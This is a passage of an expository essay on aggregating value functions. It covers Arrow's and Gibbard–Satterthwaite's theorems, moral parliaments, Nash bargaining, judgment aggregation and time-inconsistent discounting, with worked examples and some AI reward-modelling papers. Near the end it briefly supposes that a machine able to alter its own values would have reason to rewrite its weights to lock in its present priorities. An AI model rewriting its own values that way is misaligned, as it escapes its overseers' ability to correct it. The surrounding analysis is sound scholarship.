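*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses this family with *p* no greater than 1 to combine several objectives when training language models. It cites a result showing that the family follows from conditions such as symmetry and indifference to the overall scale. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks plans in the same order as the Nash product with a fallback of zero. In the limit as *p* goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score matters.

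| *p* | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 4.7 | **6.1** | 4 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4 | **5.2** |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 0 | 4 | **4.9** |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **4.3** |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | **4** | 3.7 |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 0 | 0 | **4** | 2 |

B wins if *p* is above about 0.64, D wins if *p* is between about −1.4 and 0.64, and C wins if *p* is lower. A never wins. People who disagree about B, C and D may therefore disagree only about how much priority to give to low scores.

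Every rule in this family except the average and maximin depends on where zero is. Adding 100 to every score would change the winner at *p* = 0 from D to B, because the proportional differences between the scores would become small.

A low *p* has a drawback when we are pooling evidence. If a plan is worth 10 and two people estimate its value at 5 and 15, the average of their estimates is 10, the geometric mean is 8.7 and the lowest is 5. Lowering *p* reduces a plan's score when people disagree about it, as the cautious rules for combining reward models do. This is useful if a high score is more likely to be a mistake than a low one, or if overrating a plan is more dangerous than underrating it. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, which makes low harmlessness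 scores count for more before adding them to helpfulness scores. An AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum in 75 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Another natural rule is to compare the plans two at a time and let the majority decide each comparison. This fails for the nine people because A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats D by 7 to 2, and D beats A by 5 to 4, so each of these three plans loses to another.

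A chair who controls the order of the votes can then make any of the four options win. To get C, the chair starts with a vote between B and D, which B wins. B then loses to A, and A loses to C by 5 to 4. C wins overall, although seven of the nine people prefer both B and D to C.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some problem of this kind. He considered rules that turn a list of individual rankings into an overall ranking, and set these conditions:

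- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and its results are consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above D, A is above D.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking. This is the unanimity condition.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
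- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else thinks.

Arrow's theorem is that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

Majority voting fails on consistency, and the Borda count fails on independence. Suppose the group of three move A from last place to second, still below B. Nobody has changed their order of A and B, but A's Borda count rises from 14 to 20, overtaking B's 17. Copying one person's ranking satisfies every condition except the ban on dictators.

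Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the sum because the sum uses people's scores, not just their rankings. Its order of A and B depends only on people's scores for A and B, it respects unanimity, it has no dictator, and it never ranks options in a cycle. Summing requires scores that we can compare between people. Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough. Arrow's impossibility result still applies if the overall ranking must stay the same whenever we change the unit or zero point of one person's scores.

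The Nash product may look like a counterexample, since it doesn't need a common unit. But it compares A with B by looking at a third thing, everyone's scores for the fallback, so it violates independence. (Writers on bargaining use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition, that removing options nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. The Nash product satisfies that one if the fallback stays the same.)

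Independence of irrelevant alternatives is less obviously a requirement when we are pooling evidence. If someone ranks B first and A last among four options, that is some evidence that they think B is much better than A, and stronger evidence than if they had ranked the two next to each other. The Borda count uses this evidence. Rank gaps are a crude guide to the intensity of a preference, but if we have nothing better, it would be strange to ignore them because they involve other options.

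### Gaining by exaggeration

So far everyone has reported their real scores, but people sometimes have a reason not to. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in 1973 and 1975. Their result applies to any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every possible combination of rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Either such a rule has a dictator, or in some situation a person can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Gibbard's version also covers scores and other kinds of ballot.

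When scores are summed, one person can change the outcome by exaggerating. Suppose B leads D by 55 to 49. One member of the group of two, whose real scores are 0 for B and 2 for D, reports 10 for D. This raises D's total to 57, so D wins and that person gains 2 points. Other people can exaggerate in response. If two members of the original group of four report 0 for both B and D, A wins with 42 points, provided nobody else exaggerates. Once everybody does this, the scores may be a poor guide to what people value.

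The trick does not work with the median in this case. When one member of the group of two reports 10 for D, D's median stays at 6 and B still wins. But by the theorem, the median has the same weakness in other situations.

A mistake in a value function that an engineer has written down can have the same effect on a sum as a deliberate exaggeration, as when one badly overrated project wins. The theorem matters more when people know how their answers will be used, because they can exaggerate to move the result. Errors in honest estimates, by contrast, may cancel when the estimates are averaged.

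### A parliament of moral theories

A single person who is unsure which moral theory is right has to combine several value functions. One option is to average them, weighting each theory by the probability the person assigns to it. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested a different approach, which he was developing with Toby Ord. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and we do what the parliament decides.

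If someone assigns 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, a plain majority vote would always favour egoism. Bostrom's parliamentary model avoids this by having the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which makes a small party's votes worth bargaining for. The parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes, so nobody has to act on an unlucky draw. In Bostrom's example, the person might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. He called the model a metaphor that isn't literally correct and leaves some details open.

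For example, suppose the nine landowners have seats in such a parliament. If each group votes for its favourite, the delegates expect A to win with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9. The groups of three and two might instead consider voting together for D.

| Expected score per person | Group of four | Group of three | Group of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their favourite | 7.67 | 3.89 | 1.33 |
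| The three and the two vote for D | 7.78 | 3.89 | 1.56 |

The group of two gains. The group of three loses nothing, so a small favour on another matter should be enough to win its votes. Even the group of four does better in expectation, because it likes D more than C. D then has five votes to A's four, and the parliament chooses D. The four get 6 points each instead of the 7.78 they expected, so the trick works only on imaginary delegates, since real ones would notice that the lottery never takes place.

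In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea with the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters but not that of clams, 10 per cent that the welfare of clams matters as well, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. The pie is the best choice under the theory she thinks most likely, and the linguine has the highest chance of being permissible, at 50 per cent. But most of the delegates strongly object to the pie and some strongly object to the linguine, while none strongly object to the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore think the parliament would probably settle on the curry. This is their judgement of what the delegates would do, because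 the example doesn't include scores for calculating the result.

They also argue that a parliament is better than an average at finding compromises. Suppose one theory scores option X at 10 and option Y at 1, the other reverses those scores, and both score option Z at 5. Whatever weights we use, the average scores of X and Y sum to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or higher and Z can't win. But many people would prefer Z to an option that is barely acceptable under one of the theories.

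This argument is weaker if we can toss a coin. A fair toss between X and Y has an expected score of 5.5 on both theories, so if both evaluate risks by expected value, the toss is better than Z on both. Someone who still prefers Z must care about something besides the expected score on each theory. If Z scored 6, it would beat the toss, and it would have the highest weighted average as long as neither theory's weight was above five-ninths.

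### Bargaining with the Nash product

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined negotiations with a formula. If theory *i* has credence *p*ᵢ, gives an option the score *u*ᵢ and gives the fallback the score *d*ᵢ, the best option is the one with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

The options include lotteries. The formula doesn't need a common unit for the theories, and splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the result, because *x*^0.3 × *x*^0.2 = *x*^0.5.

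Suppose two theories rank two options in opposite order, and the fallback gives each theory the score of its worse option. If each theory's scores run from 0 to 1, a lottery that gives the first theory's preferred option a chance of *q* has a value of *q*^*p*₁ × (1 − *q*)^*p*₂. This is highest when *q* equals *p*₁, the credence in the first theory, so the best lottery gives each option a chance equal to the credence in the theory that prefers it. If a third option scores 0.7 on both theories, choosing it with certainty is better than any lottery whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

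The result can depend on whether we treat two decisions separately or together. In one example, Jenny has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give money either to prevent human extinction or to help local homeless people. The decision about money matters much more under the utilitarian theory, while the decision about killing matters much more under the common-sense theory.

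| | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies the formula to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, which scores an expected 0 on both theories. If she considers the decisions together, she lets two die and gives the money to prevent extinction, which scores 9 on both. Averaging the theories gives this second answer whether or not she separates the decisions. Nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think bargaining's dependence on how decisions are grouped counts against it. Newberry and Ord find the same difficulty with their parliament, which can also have majority cycles when it decides one question at a time. Plant (2022), in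 *Wheeling and dealing*, is less worried, because planning a life is complicated even for someone certain about morality.

Bargaining appeals more to people who don't want an improbable theory with enormous stakes to decide everything. Plant compares two gambles, each an alternative to saving one life for certain. The first is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The second is converting someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and on which a conversion is as good as saving a billion lives. Plant thinks it is reasonable to take the first gamble but not the second, whereas averaging treats them alike. Under bargaining, an improbable theory's small credence limits its influence. But Newberry and Ord cite Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty either lets tiny chances of huge stakes dominate, is too timid about them, or leads to inconsistent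 choices.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls it an open question how the two compare.

### Fallbacks and threats

In ordinary bargaining, the fallback is whatever would happen if talks broke down. No actual talks take place between moral theories, so somebody has to choose the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the lowest score each theory gives to any available option, a lottery that follows each theory with a probability equal to its credence, and doing nothing.

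The choice of fallback can decide the result. With a fallback of zero for everyone, the Nash product gave the landowners plan D. If the group of two would instead be at −3 without an agreement, perhaps because they most need the land, plan B wins and they get 0. Their bargaining position is weaker because they have more to lose from a breakdown. If the fallback is a lottery over the three groups' favourites, none of the four plans is better than the fallback for everyone, but some lotteries over the plans are, such as one that chooses A with probability 3/7 and D with probability 4/7.

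A bad option that nobody would choose can also move the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter and has four applications:

| | If all sentient animals matter | If only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

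Suppose the two theories have equal credence and the fallback is each theory's lowest score. With the experiments on the list, the fallback is −50 and 0, and cash has the higher product, at 600 (60 × 10) against 585 (65 × 9) for eradicating the disease. Without them, the fallback is 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the higher product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the fallback after removing every option that scores lower than some other option on one theory and no higher on any other theory. This removes the experiments, so the grant-maker funds the eradication whether or not they were on the list.

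Threats are harder to deal with. Suppose the group of two could ruin the plot if the talks failed, leaving the other seven people at −100 each and themselves at 0. Plan C, the pair's favourite, then has the highest Nash product. The other seven gain almost the same amount over −100 under every plan, so the product depends mainly on the gains of the two people who made the threat.

A party can have this advantage without threatening anyone. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence scores its favourite option at 1, the alternative at 0 and the fallback at −1,000. A theory with 1 per cent credence scores the alternative at 1, and both the first theory's favourite and the fallback at 0. The formula then chooses the alternative for certain, because switching to it from the favourite reduces the likelier theory's gain over the fallback by only about a thousandth, while raising the unlikely theory's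 gain from zero to its maximum. So bargaining doesn't always prevent an improbable theory from deciding the outcome.

One reply is to choose a fallback that nobody can make worse, such as the lottery over favourites. A person weighing moral theories can do this, since no theory can carry out a threat. People who share a plot of land can agree to ignore threats when they calculate the product, but the threats remain, and someone who does badly under the calculation can still walk away. If we choose the fallback because it gives acceptable results, the formula no longer provides an independent reason to accept them.

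### Why delegates might not want to learn

Studying ethics can be very valuable to someone who is unsure which theory is right. Plant points out that bargaining may not account for this, because each delegate is already certain of a theory and cares only about how many resources go to that theory.

Suppose a donor has 100 units of money and gives 40 per cent credence to theory 1 and 60 per cent to theory 2. Each theory recommends a different charity and assigns no value to the other. If the donor divides the money in proportion to credence, theory 1's charity gets 40 units and theory 2's gets 60. Now suppose that a year of study would reveal for certain which theory is right, and that the donor would then give all the money to that theory's charity. On the donor's present credences, theory 1's charity has a 40 per cent chance of getting all 100 units, so its expected amount is still 40, and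 the expected amount for theory 2's charity is still 60. A delegate for either theory who cares about the expected amount would therefore not give up any money to pay for the study.

But the study is valuable. The donor's present plan does 60 units of good if theory 2 is right and 40 if theory 1 is, so its expected good is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52 units. With the right answer, the donor would do 100 units of good.

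Plant tentatively suggests adding some undecided delegates, who would value evidence because it would help them make up their minds. Another reply is to let each delegate predict the study's result assuming its own theory is true. Theory 1's delegates then expect to go from 40 units to 100, and theory 2's delegates expect to go from 60 to 100. Weighting these gains of 60 and 40 by the credence in each theory gives 48, exactly what the study is worth to the donor. This seems a good repair, though it requires the delegates to hold contradictory expectations.

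### Choosing one function, drawing lots or dividing the money

We can also decide without combining the functions' scores. The donor could follow the more likely theory, draw lots between the theories, or divide the money between their charities.

| | Good done if theory 2 is right (60 per cent) | Good done if theory 1 is right (40 per cent) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow theory 2 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
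| Draw lots, 60 to 40 | 60 on average | 40 on average | 52 |
| Divide the money, 60 to 40 | 60 | 40 | 52 |

Following one theory does the most expected good here because the theories' stakes are equal. In general, though, this method ignores stakes and depends on how we count theories. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism. If utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible versions, each has only 9 per cent, so egoism becomes the favourite theory. This person might then have to do something they are 90 per cent sure is wrong.

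Drawing lots avoids the problem of counting, since the ten versions together keep their 90 per cent chance. It also gives people no reason to lie about their favourite, because a person's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the result. But the result may be an option that almost everyone dislikes. For the landowners, a draw has an expected total of 45 points, compared with 55 for B and 49 for D. Neither a draw nor following a single function could choose D, because D is nobody's first choice.

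Dividing the money has the same expected result as drawing lots but guarantees each theory a share, which many people find appealing. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) note that some philanthropists seem to distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Dividing the money in proportion to credence can maximize the Nash product, but drawing lots for the whole sum scores just as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin, so they don't think the formula captures the appeal of dividing.

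Kaczmarek and colleagues also give a case where dividing goes wrong. A donor is torn between a theory that favours creating more people and one that favours creating fewer. If she divides her savings equally between fertility treatment and contraception, the two projects cancel out. Both theories rank spending everything on bed nets against malaria above this split, although neither ranks it first.

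In another case, giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and canaries in another, and a flood is coming. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

| | Animals count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

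Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills every animal, which is the worst result on both theories. With equal weights, saving the canaries has the highest average score, 12.5, compared with 12 for blocking neither shaft. If the rule is instead the Nash product with a fallback of zero, blocking neither shaft scores highest, with 128 compared with 100 for blocking either one.

Some choices can't be divided in proportion to credence. Someone with 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others must either push him or not. Plant suggests that theories can sometimes trade over time instead. Suppose a diner slightly prefers meat to salad, but has 40 per cent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60 per cent that it is permissible. A plate that is part meat and part salad is still seriously wrong on the first theory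 and hardly better than salad on the second. Drawing lots also ignores the stakes. A better bargain is for the diner to eat the salad and later do something that matters more to the second theory, such as extra charity work. The second theory could insist on the meat because it has more credence, but it couldn't then expect the first theory to cooperate on issues that matter more to the second.

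## How coherent value functions can combine into an incoherent one

The landowners combined only their scores for whole plans. But a value function also has parts that must fit together, such as a verdict and the reasons for it, or a plan made today and the choice it requires next year. Even if each person's value function is coherent in this sense, the combined one may not be.

### Voting on reasons and on verdicts

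Suppose three judges on a hospital's ethics panel must decide whether it is wrong to share patients' records with researchers. They agree that sharing is wrong if and only if it harms patients and such harm would outweigh the benefit.

| | Sharing harms patients | Such harm would outweigh the benefit | Sharing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
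| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. As with the landowners' majority cycle, this happens because a different pair of people forms each majority.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider rules that turn individuals' yes-or-no judgements into a group's, and set three conditions:

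- The rule works for every combination of judgements that are coherent for each person.
- It treats everyone alike.
- It treats every claim alike, so the group's answer on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for all claims.

No such rule always gives the group a coherent set of judgements if the claims include two independent premises, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction. The judgements are coherent if the group takes a side on every claim, never accepts both a claim and its negation, and accepts whatever its judgements imply.

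In the panel example, two judges believe that sharing does harm, two that such harm would outweigh the benefit, and two that sharing isn't wrong. Since each claim has the support of two judges, the conditions require the group to accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the group accepts none, it must hold that sharing is wrong, because it has to take a side. But that implies that sharing does harm, which the group has not accepted.

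The panel can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the verdict, which would be to forbid sharing. But this method can impose a decision that everyone opposes. In List and Pettit's example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet two of the three accept each premise, so voting on the premises commits them to it. People may also disagree about which claims are the premises. Someone who is sure that sharing records is acceptable might treat that as a premise and infer that sharing can't be very harmful.

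The panel could instead vote only on the verdict. It would then permit sharing, but it couldn't give reasons that a majority accepts, and it would have no principle for deciding the next case. Groups can also require more than a simple majority. With three claims at issue, a threshold of more than two-thirds prevents contradictions. On a panel of three, though, this means unanimity, and these judges would not reach a decision on any of the claims.

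If the judges are pooling evidence, we can compare the accuracy of voting on the premises with that of voting on the verdict. Suppose both premises are true, and each of 101 judges is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, independently. Majority votes on the premises are almost certain to get both right. But a judge reaches the correct verdict only by accepting both premises, which happens 49 per cent of the time, so a majority vote on the verdict is right only about 42 per cent of the time. Voting on the premises isn't always better. If there are three judges and only one premise is true, it gives the right verdict 83 per cent of the time, while voting on the verdict does so 89 per cent of the time.

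Averaging numerical scores avoids the dilemma when a value function adds its parts together. If each judge scores sharing as its benefit minus its harm, the average score equals the average benefit minus the average harm. This stops working when the function multiplies its parts. Suppose one judge thinks sharing has a 90 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and another thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of doing 9. Both expect 0.9 units of harm. But the average probability is 50 per cent and the average size of the harm is 5, so the expected harm is 2.5. If the benefit is 2, both judges will approve of sharing, but someone who averages their estimates of probability and size will disapprove.

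### Agreement for opposite reasons

The same can happen when people want different things. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a water agreement that would benefit Ann in a wet year and Bob in a dry one. Without it, both get 0.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Believed probability of a wet year | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | −6 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Bob | −6 | 5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | | −1 |

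Both want the agreement, and the average of their expected values is 3.9. But their points total −1 whatever the weather, so the agreement is certain to do more harm than good if we count their points equally. They agree only because they benefit from opposite weather and each expects the weather that benefits them.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement for conflicting reasons spurious unanimity. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing that way of life. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge. An outsider who relies on people's preferences needs to know the reasons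 behind them, and here those reasons conflict.

He thinks that this can happen even when nobody is uncertain about the consequences. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group, the cynics, welcomes the first effect and dislikes the second, and the other group, the sentimentalists, does the reverse. We can give their views numbers:

| | End of the old way of life | Better-off poor | Bridge |
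|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Sentimentalists | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If these scores describe what the two groups want, the bridge seems a reasonable compromise, and Mongin's objection is less convincing than it was for uncertain prospects. But if they are estimates of value by a single standard, the agreement is weak evidence that the bridge is good. Each group may be right about the effect it dislikes and wrong about the other, in which case the bridge is worth −2 and both groups overrate it by 4 points. Value functions can therefore make different mistakes about the parts of an outcome but the same mistake about the whole, and comparing their totals does not reveal it.

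### Averaging beliefs as well as values

Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. Without that assumption, a group generally can't average both beliefs and values and still respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, credit such impossibility results to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and to Mongin (1995). Mongin assumes that the individuals and the group all maximise expected value, and that the individuals differ enough in their beliefs and values. If the group must share every strict preference that its members unanimously hold, the result is a form of dictatorship, in which the group copies one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no group preference is possible.

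When people disagree about probabilities, a group can be forced to reject a bet that all its members accept. Suppose Ann gains 1 in a wet year and loses 8.9 in a dry one, while Bob gains 1 in a dry year and loses 8.9 in a wet one. Ann thinks a wet year is 90 per cent likely and Bob thinks a dry year is 90 per cent likely, so each expects to gain 0.01 and accepts the bet. If the group puts the chance of a wet year anywhere between 11 and 89 per cent, it expects both of them to lose and must reject the bet, however it weights their interests.

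The group could adopt Ann's forecast instead. It would then expect Ann to gain 0.01 and Bob to lose 7.91, so it would accept the bet only if it gave Bob's interests almost no weight. If we multiplied Bob's stakes by a thousand, he would still want the bet, and the group would have to give his interests even less weight. To accept every such bet that both want, the group must either share Ann's beliefs and ignore Bob's interests entirely, or share Bob's beliefs and ignore Ann's interests entirely.

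Gilboa and his co-authors respond by weakening the unanimity condition. They illustrate the problem with a duel between two men. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. The economists argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men agree, though they don't claim that society should forbid it. In their view, a group has to respect unanimity only between options for which everyone accepts the same probabilities. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its beliefs are a weighted sum of its members' beliefs and its values are a weighted sum of their values.

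The group can weight people's forecasts differently from their interests. If Ann is a meteorologist, it can rely mostly on her forecast and still count Bob's interests equally. This suits the many cases in which people need to pool evidence about the facts but compromise on what they want. If Ann and Bob get equal weight in both forecasts and interests, the group gives a wet year a probability of 0.5 and scores the water agreement at −0.5, so it turns the agreement down. Someone who averages Ann's and Bob's finished scores for the agreement will approve it, because those scores already contain their forecasts. Averaging value functions that score final outcomes, then applying one shared forecast, is therefore safer than averaging people's scores for policies.

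The shared forecast shouldn't always be an average, however. Mongin describes an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. A person who drew a white ball thinks the other ball is probably black, and so answers 10 per cent. If both answer 10 per cent, any average of their answers is also 10 per cent. But an observer who knows how the game works can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

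Mongin shows that a group that maximises expected value and follows even a restricted unanimity condition has to accept the two people's mistaken judgement. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the condition proposed by Gilboa and his co-authors. It adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply that condition would already know enough to pool their private information.

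Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different restriction. They hold that tastes cannot be wrong, but incompatible beliefs may show that someone is mistaken. They therefore count a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. The water agreement fails this test because it benefits Ann in expectation only if the chance of a wet year is above 55 per cent, and Bob only if it is below 45 per cent.

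### Averaging people who discount the future

People's value functions can also differ in how much weight they give to later benefits. Suppose one member of a two-person household has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each period of delay multiplies a benefit's weight by 0.9. The other has a discount factor of 0.5. The table shows the weight each person gives to a benefit in each period.

| Periods from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
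|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient member | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Impatient member | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The household can have 10 now or 13 next period. When its members' valuations are averaged, 13 next period is worth only 9.1, so it takes the 10. If both options are two periods further off, the 10 is worth 5.3 and the 13 is worth nearly 5.6, so it plans to wait for the 13. But two periods later it faces the original choice and takes the 10. Neither member would change their mind like this, because the patient one always prefers to wait and the impatient one always prefers the 10.

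The average changes because the impatient member's weights shrink faster. The patient member accounts for half the total weight now, 76 per cent two periods ahead and 99.7 per cent ten periods ahead. Averaging two such value functions therefore makes plans for the distant future depend almost entirely on the more patient one.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any weighted sum of value functions with different discount factors has this bias towards the present, provided the functions agree on how good each benefit is when it arrives. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit *t* periods away is 1/(1 + *t*). Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and usually treat it as a flaw in an individual's reasoning.

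Their main theorem covers other rules as well as sums. In the published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), it states that if people discount the future at all differently, every way of combining their functions that respects unanimity and has no dictator is inconsistent over time. Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which one person chose payments for others with different discount factors. About three-quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

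Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the theorem assumes both consistency and that the group judges the future the same way at every date. If the group may change its members' weights over time, it can keep to its plans by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor every period. After two periods, the household's weights would be 76 per cent for the patient member and 24 per cent for the other. The household would then value 13 next period at about 10.5, and would wait as planned.

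In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial agents that serve several people or objectives. He imagines an agent that can either work or play in each period. Playing is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while working is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
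|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

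Pitis proves that if the agent must combine the objectives' value functions as Harsanyi's theorem requires, no reward that depends only on its current situation and action can avoid this in general. He avoids it by letting the reward depend on history. The agent stores one extra number for each objective and uses it to update that objective's weight by the same rule as Millner and Heal's. After one period of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work.

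This makes the agent consistent by binding it to its first-period preferences. Later generations might reasonably object to living by their ancestors' priorities, and play eventually loses all its weight. Pitis therefore suggests that the agent should gradually replace the old weights with current ones. In one of his simulations, preferences shift over ten periods towards enjoying occasional play. An agent that retains 95 per cent of its accumulated weights each period plays once, works for 23 periods and then plays every tenth period. Judged by its first-period preferences, this scores 3.163, compared with 3.200 for binding the agent permanently and 2.635 for letting it start afresh each period.

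Averaging the discount factors themselves is a simpler way to be consistent, and it gives the household a factor of 0.7. By Jackson and Yariv's theorem, this must sometimes override a unanimous preference. Suppose an investment pays 48 now, costs 140 next period and pays 100 the period after.

| Discount factor | Value of the investment |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 |
| 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 |
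| 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Both members of the household want the investment, but the averaged discount factor rejects it. If they have different tastes, rejecting it seems hard to justify. But if both are estimating a correct discount factor of 0.7, they err in opposite directions and their agreement is spurious. Pitis notes that his impossibility result would not hold if there were an objective discount factor to apply to everyone, and leaves open whether there is one.

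### How much incoherence matters

An incoherent value function can cost its owner money. Suppose the household has a right to receive 10 in two periods. It values 13 in three periods slightly more, so it pays a trader 0.2 now to swap. Two periods later, it prefers 10 immediately to 13 a period later, and pays another 0.8 to switch back. It ends up with the 10 it was originally due, but has paid 1 in total. The household could avoid this loss by refusing the first exchange, if it foresaw the second, or by signing a contract that forbids it to switch back.

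A machine that could alter its own values would have a reason to rewrite its weights now, in the way that Millner and Heal describe, because its future choices would be too impatient when judged by its present function. This incentive is a more precise version of Goetz's worry that averaged values would be unstable because they conflict with each other. Rewriting the weights would make the machine consistent, but whatever weights it had on the day of the change would govern everything it did afterwards.

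Some groups don't have to behave like a single agent. Mongin points out that even if individuals ought to maximise expected value, the claim that groups should too needs its own argument. A town that votes once on how to spend a bequest will never meet the trader, so it can settle for a decision that most people accept for different reasons. Coherence matters more for groups that have to explain themselves or pursue a purpose over time. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that in January promises lower taxes, in June promises more defence spending, and in September must vote on whether to cut other spending. A machine that acts on an averaged function for years is much more like the party than the town, so coherence matters more for it too.

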